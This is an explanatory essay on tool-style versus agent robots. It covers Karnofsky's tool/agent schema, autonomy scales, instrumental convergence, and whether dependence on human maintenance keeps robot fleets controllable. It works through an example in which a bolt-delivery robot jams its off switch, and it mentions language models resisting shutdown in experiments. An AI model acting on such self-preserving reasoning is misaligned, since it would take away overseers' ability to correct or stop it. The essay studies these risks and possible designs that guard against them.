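# Tool-Style AI: Narrow Robots That Carry Out Assigned Tasks

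## What is a tool-style robot, and how does it differ from an agent?

Tool-style AI means building machines that each do an assigned job and have no aims beyond it. Tool-style robots include welding arms, vacuum cleaners and warehouse pickers, which work within limits that people set and depend on people to keep them running. The rival approach is to build agents, which choose and carry out their own actions to achieve a goal, and to make them as broadly capable as possible. People who favour tools expect them to provide most of the benefits of AI with far less danger that people will lose control of it. Doubters think the boundary between tool and agent will blur as machines improve, or that companies will find agents too profitable not to build.

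The distinction comes from an argument about software. In 2011 and 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned the Singularity Institute, a small research group that expected very capable AI to be dangerous by default and wanted to work out how to give it benign goals. Karnofsky objected that the institute assumed such an AI would have goals at all.

### Google Maps and the two-step schema

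Karnofsky first tried the idea out on Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who took the institute's worries seriously. In the edited record of their phone call and emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky sketched a two-line program. The first line passes data and a hypothetical action to a prediction function, and the second prints the prediction. Karnofsky thought this program, which only prints predictions, would already count as artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI able to do nearly all the mental work that people do) if the function were as good as human judgement and ran on better hardware with more data.

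A year later Karnofsky (2012), in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, took Google Maps as the everyday model. The software scores possible routes by such things as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver may follow it, change a setting and look again, or ignore it. Karnofsky generalised this into a pair of instruction sets, which in plain pseudocode look like this:

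```
TOOL
1. Find the action A that scores highest on P, given the data D.
2. Show the user A, its likely effects, and other actions that score well.

AGENT
1. Find the action A that scores highest on P, given the data D.
2. Do A.
```

P is whatever measure matters for the job, such as minutes on the road. Line 1 is the only part that requires intelligence, and it is the same in a tool and an agent. The institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted a fuller draft of the program in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). In that draft, line 1 turns the user's request into a scoring rule, goes through the possible actions one by one, predicts what each would lead to, scores the prediction, and keeps the best action so far. A single command follows, which is "report" in a tool, and changing it to "execute" makes the program an agent.

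Karnofsky argued that programmers can build a tool instead of an agent wherever they can separate the two lines. Neither line of the tool tells it to raise P in the world, so its instructions give it no reason to mislead the user.

Tallinn pointed out that a tool can also be turned into an agent, since anyone could combine the predictor with a trivial "master" program that keeps querying it and acts on the answers. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps does not drive anyone's car unless the owner hooks the car up to it, something "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

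Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was providing 500,000 paid rides a week in 10 US markets by March 2026, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. FutureSearch reports that its cars were covering about 6 million driverless miles a week by late November. A Waymo car plans a route and then drives it, so it is an agent under Karnofsky's schema. But it takes a passenger to the airport and then waits for the next booking, which is very different from what the Singularity Institute was worried about.

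### Where robots break the schema

Robots are an awkward case for the distinction between tools and agents because people buy them to act. Yudkowsky made the point in the same reply: "Factory robots don't operate as human-worn bracelets whose blinking lights suggest motion." Cars apply stability control without first showing a dialogue box, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. In cases like these, asking a person would take more time and effort than the advice is worth. Yudkowsky meant this as a correction to Karnofsky's claim that nearly all software works as a tool, within a longer argument that even an AI that only gives advice is hard to make safe.

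An engineer sets the path of a welding arm on a car line, and the arm follows that path on every car body that arrives, without anyone's approval. It fails the tool test on line 2 because it acts, and the agent test on line 1 because it never works out which action would be best. In Amazon's account of a newer machine, Aaron Parness, a director of applied science at the company, calls the typical robot "numb and dumb." He explains that when an older type of industrial robot hits something unexpected, it either makes an emergency stop or smashes through, often without sensing the contact.

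Nobody credits the welding arm with aims, because it doesn't look for a way round a misplaced clamp. A system that pursued finished welds would. One can describe the arm as if it were maximising welds, since some utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are) will fit any set of actions. Karnofsky conceded that Google Maps can be described this way too. But if we described the arm this way, we would wrongly expect it to work around the clamp.

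A robot vacuum cleaner is less clear-cut. One commenter on Karnofsky's objection described their living-room vacuum as an agent already in daily use. That seems right under the two-line schema, at least for models that map a room, because the vacuum picks a path and drives along it. The schema therefore puts a vacuum cleaner in the same category as a superintelligence. This did little harm to Karnofsky's argument, which concerned planning software, but the schema leaves out most of what matters about robots.

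### Advisers and appliances

Some of the confusion arises because "tool" has two ordinary meanings. It can mean an adviser, like a map, which gives people information and never acts. It can also mean an appliance, like a washing machine, which acts, but only within a task someone has assigned.

Whether a program gives advice or acts on its own matters a lot. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compare a financial program that recommends trades with one that executes trades worth millions, and a medical program that suggests diagnoses to a physician with one that delivers treatment through connected devices. The software in each pair could be nearly identical.

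A tool-style robot is an appliance that performs a task people have assigned, within set limits, and has no goals beyond that task. When an AI only gives advice, a person can refuse a bad plan before it is carried out. Nobody can do this at the moment a robot acts, so its safety has to come from the limits of its task and from the machine having nothing in it that would lead it past those limits. Karnofsky's argument about the missing "execute" command doesn't apply to a robot, because a robot has that command.

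Mistakes can also matter more when an AI system has a body. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade AI systems from 0 to 5 on "efficacy", their power to change their surroundings, and the grade depends partly on where a system works. A system that handles physical objects directly gets a 3 even with a small repertoire of actions, while one that works only through human intermediaries needs much wider influence to get the same grade. They reason that nobody can simply reset the physical world after a mistake. They acknowledge that the grades are rough, but giving more weight to physical action seems right, because even a slow, simple robot can crush a hand.

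Other writers have used the appliance idea under different names. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a "task-based" AGI that carries out short-term goals its users identify, and contrasts it with a system that does its own long-term planning. The example task is to paint all cars pink, and the difficulty is doing so without also filling the reachable universe with pink cars. The physicist Anthony Aguirre's proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) is closer to robots as they now exist. Aguirre wants governments to block AGI and industry to build "Tool AI" instead. Examples include "competent but narrow and controllable agents", so a system that acts can still be a tool in Aguirre's sense, as long as its scope has firm limits.

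### Capability, generality and autonomy

Aguirre's essay also includes a diagram that classifies such machines by three overlapping properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Full AGI combines all three at or above the level of top human experts, and Aguirre considers it the most dangerous. *Engineering the future*, the Keep the Future Human chapter on what to build instead, describes systems with only one of the properties as the least worrying. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor intelligent. A small language model is general but has little autonomy or intelligence. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is highly intelligent at a single game. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier. Aguirre does not claim that tools are harmless, and compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

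Capability, which Aguirre calls intelligence, is how well a system does what it does. For a robot, it has to include physical as well as mental skill.

Generality is the range of tasks a system can do, and a narrow system can do only one kind or a few. Aguirre adds that narrow AI needs retraining before it can take on anything new. Narrowness makes the scope of a machine's behaviour predictable, but not necessarily each result. A top chess program plays moves that no person foresaw, but it does nothing except play chess. A robot's body can limit its tasks further. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner can't climb a ladder, whatever software it runs.

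Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without a person deciding or approving each step. The welding arm runs all night with nobody near it, but an engineer decided each of its steps in advance. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who say that a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of on what it perceives and learns. By that test, the arm has almost no autonomy. A replacement that found the seams for itself might have a good deal, even if it made exactly the same welds.

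A system can score higher on one of these properties than on another. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave a Waymo car 4 out of 5 for autonomy but only 2 for generality, because it only drives. They gave ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot that could not take actions online, a 2 for autonomy and a 3 for generality. *Position* (2023), a proposal for grading progress towards AGI, likewise separates depth of performance from breadth, and treats autonomy as depending on how people deploy a system.

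These classifications are partly a matter of judgment. Aguirre classes AlphaGo as "capable but narrow and very controllable", while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate its autonomy at 3, higher than ChatGPT-3.5's, because it evaluates and plays its moves without oversight. Both descriptions are fair, because AlphaGo chooses its own moves but not whether to play. A robot can likewise have wide freedom over how to do a job and no say over which job it does, and a single autonomy score doesn't show that difference.

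### Goals that end and goals that do not

Aguirre's diagram leaves out whether a goal ever ends, which matters a great deal for robots. An open-ended goal is never finished, so more time, resources or influence always help. A robot told to weld the four seams on a car body is done after the fourth seam, but a robot told to make as many welds as possible could always use another hour, power supply or arm.

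A task that sounds finite may be open-ended in the robot's program. Suppose a vacuum cleaner's software picks whatever action makes it most probable that the floor is clean by noon. Because its sensors are imperfect, one pass might bring that probability to 99 percent and another to 99.9 percent, but no number of passes brings it to 100, so there is always something to gain from doing more. Now suppose the rule is to find a plan with at least a 95 percent chance of cleaning at least 90 percent of the floor, carry it out, and stop. Extra effort then gains nothing. Household vacuums are closer to this second kind, since they cover the floor and go back to the dock.

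A goal can be complicated without being open-ended. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the Waymo car 4 out of 5 for goal complexity because each trip involves balancing safety, speed and comfort while planning a route and obeying traffic rules. But each trip ends when the passenger gets out. Waymo as a business would presumably like more trips without limit, which is an open-ended goal, but the car doesn't have that goal unless someone builds it in.

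Here is how five machines come out on the four scales. The placements are rough, and they describe typical examples.

| Machine | Capability | Generality | Autonomy | Does the goal end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welding arm | Precise, with no judgement | One programmed job | Very low: an engineer fixed each step | Yes, with each part |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Modest | Floors | Middling: it picks its own path | Yes, once it has covered the floor |
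| Amazon's Vulcan picking arm | High for handling varied goods | Moving items in and out of storage bins | Middling: it picks its own grip and calls a person when stuck | Yes, with each item |
| Driverless taxi | High | Driving | High within its service area | Yes, with each trip |
| Robot dog steered by a language model | Uneven: good at writing code, clumsy with objects | Broad | Depends on the set-up | Depends on the instruction |

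Vulcan, the newer machine that Parness was introducing, shows why even a narrow job can call for some autonomy. Each storage compartment in an Amazon warehouse is about a foot square and holds up to ten items on average, in no fixed arrangement, so a fixed path like the welding arm's would be useless. Vulcan has to make choices, but only about handling the items inside the compartment. A camera on the arm finds the item and the best spot to hold it. A suction cup grabs it, and the camera checks that no other items came with it. When the software identifies an item that the arm cannot move, it passes the job to an employee.

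The robot dog is harder to place, because its makers did not settle its job in advance. Palisade Research's *Technical Report* describes a language model that saw through a robot dog's camera and issued its movement commands, with instructions to patrol a room. A patrol has no natural finish, and it goes on until somebody calls it off. (It is not greedy for resources in the way that "as many welds as possible" is, so it sits somewhere between the two kinds of goal.)

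In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) at the AI company Anthropic gave the language model Claude Opus 4.7 a series of jobs with a clear end point, such as connecting to a robot dog's camera and writing a program to detect a beach ball. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved the commands. The model completed four tasks in under ten minutes total, compared with about three hours for the faster of two human teams the year before. It still could not control the dog well enough to bring the ball back.

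Both of these set-ups used a general language model to control a four-legged robot. In one, the model sent its own movement commands on a patrol with no end point, and in the other, it worked through a list while a person approved commands. The difference came from the prompt and the permissions, which an operator can change in a minute. Someone would have to rebuild a welding arm to change its place in the table that much.

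## Why would a robot with only an assigned task be safer?

The safety case for tool-style robots responds to an older argument that a machine with a goal can become dangerous even if the goal sounds harmless. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom refined it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). They claimed that almost any open-ended goal gives a capable system reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and prevent changes to the goal. These are instrumental goals, which a system seeks because they help it achieve its original goal.

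*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a chess robot that tries to win as many games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. If it predicts that the roboticist will keep trying, its best plan may be to kill the roboticist, because its scoring rule counts only chess wins. More computing power would also help it win, as would money for chess books and tutors, so it has reasons to break into computers and rob banks. It would also resist a programmer who wanted it to play checkers, since that would leave less time for chess.

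Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom thought the word was misleading, because nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, but most people do it to avoid trouble. Likewise, the chess robot doesn't need to fear death, only to work out that it will win fewer games if it is switched off.

### What a bounded task takes away

The argument depends on several assumptions about the machine:

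1. It chooses actions by predicting how well each one serves a goal.
2. More time, resources or influence would always serve that goal better.
3. Its possible actions include some that affect its off switch, its supplies or its own program.
4. It can predict that a shutdown would interfere with the goal.
5. Nothing else it cares about outweighs the gain from resisting.

A welding arm doesn't choose its actions, so the argument doesn't apply to it. An ordinary chess program does search for the best action, but only among legal chess moves, none of which can stop a person from switching it off.

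Giving a robot a task with an end removes only the second assumption. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow considers a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gallow points out that hoarding resources or inventing technology would be irrational for this agent, because it would delay the milk. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Scientific American* that a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its off switch.

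Both can be right. Gathering resources slows a robot down on a short errand, but being switched off halfway prevents it from finishing. A bounded task therefore removes most of the robot's reasons to expand, but it still gives the robot a reason to avoid interruption.

### One hundred bolts and an off switch

Suppose a robot must deliver 100 bolts to a workbench. Its program gives it 100 points for finishing and none for stopping early, and there is a 5 percent chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. The robot's planner evaluates every action the robot could physically take, including wedging a bolt under the off switch so that nobody can press it. The program deducts 2 points for the time and battery this would use.

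If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.95 × 100 = 95. If it jams the switch, it is sure to finish and scores 100 − 2 = 98, so it jams the switch.

More generally, let p be the chance that shutdown stops the job, V the value of finishing and c the cost of interfering. Leaving the switch alone is worth (1 − p) × V, and interfering is worth V − c. Interfering is better whenever V − c > (1 − p) × V, which simplifies to:

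**p × V > c**

Here that is 5 > 2. (This assumes that jamming the switch always works. If people would punish the robot for it somehow, that goes into c.)

The inequality also shows how much a bounded task helps. If a stiff cover over the switch raised c to 6, this robot would not interfere. Suppose instead that it were told to deliver as many bolts as possible, earned one point per bolt, and expected to work another 1,000 shifts of 100 bolts each. It would then lose about 100,000 points if it were permanently shut down. With the same 5 percent risk, it would interfere whenever c was below 5,000.

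Designers can also make the inequality fail, or make it irrelevant, without a stiff cover:

| Design | p | V (what shutdown costs the robot) | c | p × V | Does it interfere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans over every action | 0.05 | 100 | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| Has no action that affects the switch | 0.05 | 100 | None to pay | 5 | No, it can't |
| Counts shutdown as no loss | 0.05 | 0 | 2 | 0 | No |
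| Has no notion of shutdown | 0 | 100 | 2 | 0 | No |

A designer can make the action unavailable by having the planner pick from a fixed list, such as driving along marked aisles and releasing bolts at the bench. The robot would still gain 5 points from a jammed switch, but nothing on the list jams it. However, permitted actions can combine in ways the designer missed. For example, a robot that may drive anywhere could park where nobody can reach it.

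To make shutdown count as no loss, the designer could award the same 100 points when a person presses the switch. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 100 and jamming it is worth 98. But the designer must balance the points carefully. If the delivery itself uses 10 points of battery, the robot nets 90 for working and 100 for being switched off immediately, so it scores higher by pressing its own switch. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a general result of this kind, which Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent that prefers what happens if it stays on will prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, and an agent that prefers what happens after shutdown will press it. *Shutdown-Seeking AI* proposes building the second kind of agent, with being shut down as its only final goal.

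Indifference also has a drawback. Thorstad describes agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. The agents move around a grid collecting coins, and pressing a button makes the game last longer. An ordinary agent presses the button whenever the extra time would earn it more coins, but a perfectly neutral agent presses it only about half the time, however many coins it gives up. A delivery robot trained this way might not recharge, even when recharging would let it finish its task.

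The last row of the table describes many simple robots today. The planner represents aisles, bolts and battery charge, but not the possibility that a person will switch the robot off, so it acts as if p were 0 when the real chance is 5 percent. This protection lasts only while the robot lacks this information. A robot that learned from its own logs that one run in twenty ends early could estimate p at 0.05 even if no one had explained the switch to it. Some language models have already resisted shutdown in experiments.

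### How much would an agent resist?

Tools would have no safety advantage over agents if agents were harmless, and some philosophers think the danger from agents is overstated. Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, yet few try to become billionaires, because it takes a long time and is likely to fail. Gallow then models a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and asks which choices it would make more often than if it chose at random. The agent leans towards leaving less to chance, keeping its desires and having more choices later, but not towards survival or gathering resources. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the finding about desires, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

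However, random desires are a poor model of a working robot's goals. Shutdown would serve some random desires better and staying on would serve others, so they partly cancel out. For a robot with a delivery to make, shutdown usually interrupts the task. Gallow grants that training an AI for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task, but sets this aside.

Thorstad objects that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want. For example, Thorstad's dog picks up something disgusting on a walk because it would rather eat it than leave it, but once Thorstad tells the dog to drop it, the dog would rather do that. We can model this in the bolt example by adding 50 points to c for defying a person's request. The robot now compares 5 with 52, so it leaves the switch alone.

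So an agent with good enough values could be safe too. But its designers would have to instil that respect for requests and make sure it held up in situations they never tested. They would not have to do this for a cart whose planner has no action for touching the switch. Thorstad is also concerned with existential catastrophe, and argues that the existing evidence falls well short of showing that AI would resist shutdown when its actions were leading to one. Robots can do harm on a much smaller scale. One that keeps moving for ten seconds after someone presses its stop button may injure somebody.

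### Risks that grow with autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, argues that risks to people increase as users hand over more control. This is a second case for limited machines, and it doesn't rely on resistance to shutdown.

Mitchell and colleagues sort AI systems into five levels. At the first, a program prints the model's output, which doesn't affect what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a programmer wrote. At the third, it chooses which function to run and with what inputs. At the fourth, it chooses whether to continue and which step comes next. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code of its own. The fifth level, which they call fully autonomous, is the only one they oppose building. They prefer semi-autonomous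 systems, where people keep some control.

They then looked at how a rising level affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They expect both the benefits and the risks to grow for some values, including efficiency and assistance to users, but mainly the risks for safety, privacy and security. One reason is that mistakes build on each other. A robot that makes the right decision 99 percent of the time will get through 50 decisions without an error only about 60 percent of the time. If nobody is checking, it may act on the first error for the rest of the job. Actions that are safe one at a time can also be harmful together. And a system that writes its own code can keep producing behaviour that people didn't think of and so couldn't set guardrails around.

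Mitchell and colleagues also recall that in 1980, computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error.

Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on research papers, product descriptions, surveys and news reports, and they don't compare accident rates at different levels of autonomy. Their levels also suit software better than robots, because they measure who decides the program's steps but not how hard the machine can hit someone. They list bomb disposal and hazardous factory work among the possible benefits of robotic agents. If more autonomy means that nobody has to stand near the bomb, it may reduce the overall risk to people. I therefore read their claim as being about machines doing the same job in the same place.

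Supporters of full autonomy reply that artificial general intelligence could help with problems like climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that if people do build it, they should still keep some control over it.

### Robots as owned tools

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson also wants robots to remain tools, but her reasons have more to do with responsibility. Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, says the title means "Robots should be servants you own." People decide a robot's goals, either by writing them directly or by choosing how it will learn. So Bryson thinks people are responsible for what it does, usually the operator, or the manufacturer if the robot was badly made.

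Bryson worries that calling a robot responsible lets organisations escape blame too easily. In the chapter's example of an unstaffed railway station, the ticket machines usually work well, but when an early Sunday train fails to stop, nobody is there to apologise or find a taxi to the airport. Bryson expects the same thing to happen with armed robots, and argues that blame should stay with the people who command them.

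An off switch is also useful only if people are willing to press it. In the 1990s Bryson worked on a humanoid robot that did not function at all, yet well-educated colleagues volunteered that unplugging it would be unethical. Bryson proposes making robots that nobody has duties towards. To do this, Bryson says, builders should back up a robot's memory continuously, mass-produce its body and avoid a human shape if they can. Then no one would have to hesitate over whether to save a person or a robot from a burning building. Backups don't by themselves remove a robot's incentive to resist being turned off, since a robot with a perfect backup still fails to deliver today's bolts if someone turns it off.

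Bales (2024) develops a moral objection to building willing servants in *Against Willing Servitude*. Suppose future AIs have moral status, meaning that they matter for their own sake, and that they enjoy serving people and are free to leave. Bales argues that creating them would still be wrong, other things being equal, because their makers would have shaped their desires to suit the makers' own interests. Bales compares these AIs with a wife in a thought experiment by the philosopher Thomas Hill. She buys the clothes her husband likes and invites the guests he wants to see. Much of the argument also applies to an AI that simply wants to vacuum or fold laundry.

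Bryson had already answered a similar objection. In a 2016 update to *Clones should not be slaves* (2015), Bryson agreed that people shouldn't own moral subjects. But people will own whatever they manufacture, so they should not manufacture moral subjects in the first place. (Bryson has also stopped using the slave line in talks, because the word always brings its human history with it.)

Bales and Bryson could therefore agree on what to avoid building, but they differ on how easy it is to avoid. Bryson treats it as a design choice, and says that connecting perception to action does not make something a moral subject. Bales says that nobody knows what produces consciousness, and that possible signs of moral status include navigating, reasoning and making decisions. Prescott's *Robots are not just tools* also challenges a set of British principles for robotics for assuming that robots are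 just tools. Bryson's answer seems good enough for a welding arm, but it is harder to rely on for a robot with a mind as sophisticated as a person's, because its builders might not be able to tell whether they had made a moral subject.

Classifying AI as a tool by its nature, as some do, does not make a robot safer. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) reserves agency for beings that act with forethought and intention, and says machines currently can't. That may be a reasonable way to use the word "agent", but the bolt robot's planner jams the switch when 5 is greater than 2, whether or not it has intentions.

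### Counting the bolts forever

An agent may never finish pursuing a goal, even one with an exact number in it, just as a vacuum cleaner may never finish trying to make a clean floor as probable as possible. Bostrom imagines an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. If it has nothing better to do after making them, it will keep checking that there are 32 and gathering resources for more checks.

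The bolt robot could have the same problem. Say it has put 100 bolts on the bench, but there is a 1 percent chance that it miscounted. Correcting a miscount would save 100 points, so a recount is worth about 1 point. If that recount cuts the chance of error to 0.01 percent, another one is worth about 0.01 points. If the robot loses 0.05 points for the battery power each recount uses, it recounts once and stops, but without that penalty it never stops recounting.

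Penalizing the robot for effort can end the checking, and so can a stopping rule like the vacuum cleaner's 95 percent. A deadline also works, because if only bolts on the bench by noon count, nothing the robot does after noon can help. But none of these removes its reason to jam the switch at eleven o'clock. Bostrom's objection is a good one against any robot that tries to maximize its probability of success. It doesn't apply to a cart programmed to make ten trips with ten bolts each and then return to its charger, because the cart doesn't calculate probabilities.

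### Injuries and bad owners

Narrow robots still hurt people. Older factory robots have no instrumental goals, but they smash through unexpected obstacles, partly because they are so simple. A robot arm too simple to represent its own off switch probably can't recognize a person's hand either. Making it safer to stand next to means adding sensors and some ability to react to them, so the least autonomous robot isn't always the safest. *Keep the Future Human* calls for the kind of guarantee that other safety-critical industries use, which states the probability of failure and justifies that estimate.

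Obedience is also dangerous when the owner means harm. Keep the Future Human points out that a person who wants chemical weapons today must have the money to hire a team of chemists and then persuade them to do something plainly illegal and dangerous. Capable, loyal AI could remove that obstacle, and robots could remove it for physical work too. A government that orders guards to fire on a crowd has to worry that some will refuse, but it wouldn't have to worry about that with obedient robots.

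A narrow robot gives a bad owner fewer ways to misuse it. A welding arm, for example, can't guard a prison. But a cart that delivers bolts could also deliver a bomb. Its makers could limit where it goes and what it carries, though a skilled enough owner might remove those limits. They could instead build a robot that refuses orders it judges to be wrong, but it would need some aim of its own to judge them by, so it would no longer be a tool-style robot.

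## Does dependence on human maintenance keep robots under control?

A robot that breaks down needs somebody to repair it, even if its owner has removed its limits or its software has gone wrong. Some people therefore hope that robots will stay under control as long as humans do the maintenance, whatever goals the robots or their owners have.

Dependence on human maintenance could protect us in three ways. If a fleet of robots got out of control, technicians could stop repairing it, and it would gradually stop working. A rogue fleet that couldn't make its own parts and chips also couldn't grow beyond the robots people had built. And an AI system with long-term goals would have a reason not to kill the people who keep it running. Only the first protection depends on people noticing a problem and deciding to act.

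### What a robot fleet needs

A robot's most urgent need is electricity. Beijing's city government wants humanoid robots that can work for at least four hours on a charge by 2028, according to a newspaper commentary on the city's new plan for the industry (Cheng, 2026, *小螺号｜2000小时无故障写进硬指标，机器人要先“用得住”*). Some robots already take themselves to a charger, but the charger needs a working grid. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, points out that people run the power plants and make and install replacements for the many parts that break.

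Robots also need repairs. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026), a dissertation based on work with legged robots from four companies, calls hardware reliability and availability "persistent bottlenecks" and says such robots must have a dependable supply of spare parts. A robot that gets its instructions over a network also depends on the people who maintain the cables. *Toward Agentic Optical Networks* (2026) explains that when a fibre-optic link fails, software reports the fault, but field technicians still go out to repair the fibre or replace the module.

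Chips last longer, with AI Impacts estimating about five to seven years for a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large AI models. Replacing one takes a supply chain that Globaia's online map divides into 109 stages, from raw materials to AI services. At 32 of these, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. The machines alone wouldn't keep this chain going, because engineers hold much of the knowledge and pass it on through apprenticeship. AI Impacts notes that other organisations have found this knowledge hard to copy.

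How quickly a boycott worked would therefore depend on what people withheld. Robots would stop within hours without electricity, and over weeks or months without mechanics. If people boycotted only the chip factories, the robots could go on causing trouble for years.

### Ten thousand robots and no mechanics

Suppose a company has 10,000 robots, each of which breaks down every 50 days on average, and all its mechanics leave on the same day. (These numbers are illustrative.) Assume also that a robot is equally likely to fail on any day, however old it is. The number still working after *t* days is then:

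**10,000 × e^(−t/50)**

Here e is about 2.718. About 1,350 robots still work after 100 days, and about 7 after a year.

If robots can fix a share *r* of all failures themselves, only the remaining 1 − *r* take a robot out of service permanently, and the exponent becomes −(1 − *r*)t/50.

| Share of failures that robots fix | Working after 100 days | After 1 year | After 5 years | Time until half have stopped |
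|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,350 | 7 | 0 | 35 days |
| 90% | 8,200 | 4,800 | 260 | 11 months |
| 99% | 9,800 | 9,300 | 6,900 | 9.5 years |

Raising the share of repairs that robots do from 90 to 99 percent makes the fleet last ten times as long without human maintenance. If an owner reports only that robots do "nearly all" of the repairs, readers can't tell how long the fleet would last.

The table also assumes that the robots never run out of parts. The fleet in the bottom row would make about 70,000 repairs in its first year. If each repair used one new part, a store of 10,000 parts would last about seven weeks, and after that the robots would have to strip parts from each other. People who control the parts factory could therefore stop the fleet even if no human mechanic had worked on it for years.

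Published lifetimes for robot hands are close to the invented 50 days. *人形机器人的寿命短板* (Peng, 2026), a report on the short lives of humanoid components, includes an estimate by Dong Qinpeng of the warehouse robotics company Geek+ that a warehouse robot has to grasp something 8,000 to 10,000 times a day. Hands from leading makers last for only 300,000 to 500,000 grasps, so at that rate they would last between 30 and 62 days.

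However, hands wear out with use rather than failing at random. A fleet fitted with new hands on the same day would lose few in the first month and nearly all in the second, so the formula underestimates how many hands still work in the early weeks and overestimates how many work later. Peng describes a robot company that bought hands from a supplier and found that they broke after lifting five kilograms about 50 times. The supplier said this was not typical and that its hands had survived up to a million cycles in tests under load. According to Dong, simple two-finger grippers last well but can't pick up everything in a large warehouse.

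For whole robots, Cheng reports that Beijing's plan targets more than 2,000 hours between failures by 2028, which is 83 days of nonstop work. If the 10,000 robots just met this target and ran day and night without repairs, about 125 would still work after a year. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* is more encouraging, reporting over 1,250 hours of operation with "minimal hardware failures", most often in the forearm. But Figure AI makes the robot, and "minimal" is too vague to give a failure rate.

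Robots can also stop doing their jobs without breaking down. Neely (2026), in *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, describes a trial in which six humanoids worked a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store. Four finished the shift, one could not stock the shelves, and another came to a full rubbish bin, couldn't get round it, and walked out of the shop. A fleet without people would need a way to retrieve such a robot.

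### Cotra and Lee on self-sufficient AI

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, proposed AI that can manage without people altogether as a clearer milestone than AGI. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) thought it plausible within five to ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who has written for years about driverless cars and delivery robots, disagreed, and the magazine Asterisk arranged a debate between them.

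Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, use a demanding definition of self-sufficient AI. Such AI would have enough factories, mines, chip plants and robots to keep increasing its own population with no physical or mental work from people. If a plague killed everyone tomorrow, it would keep the power stations running, repair whatever broke, mine quartz, and turn it into new chips.

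Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10 percent within twenty years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about whether robots are held back mainly by their AI or by their bodies. Cotra thinks the main limit is AI, as it was with driverless cars, so better AI would make existing bodies much more useful. Lee thinks the hand is a serious obstacle. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it, which is harder for robots than dancing. But Lee also accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

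Repair costs matter more to Lee's case. A human body works for decades, whereas a robot whose elbow motor grinds down after a week isn't worth buying. Lee's example is Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches. They seemed to work well six years ago, and Lee expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot, but its robots aren't everywhere yet, and Lee suspects that the labour of maintaining them is part of the reason.

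Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate from production that doubled every year once everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough. Lee replied that manufacturing does follow predictable curves, but that repairability is a separate problem, which can undo a lot of growth. According to Cheng, China's industry ministry expects the country to build more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026. If that figure doubled every year, cumulative production would pass 100 million by the end of 2035, which would fit Cotra's forecast. But if each robot lasted 50 days and nobody repaired it, only about 7 million of the 51 million robots built in 2035 would be working at any one time.

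Industrial use of humanoids is also still limited. Companies shipped about 22,000 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026, but only around 4,000 went to factories and warehouses. Most went to entertainment, research and data collection.

Lee also points to tacit knowledge, the skill that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left their machines and textbooks behind, Lee argues, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out the rest from textbooks and trial and error. Lee doubts that automating a chip plant would save much, since its routine tasks are probably automatic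 already. Cotra replies that chip plants can't keep up with demand from AI companies, which is a strong reason to try.

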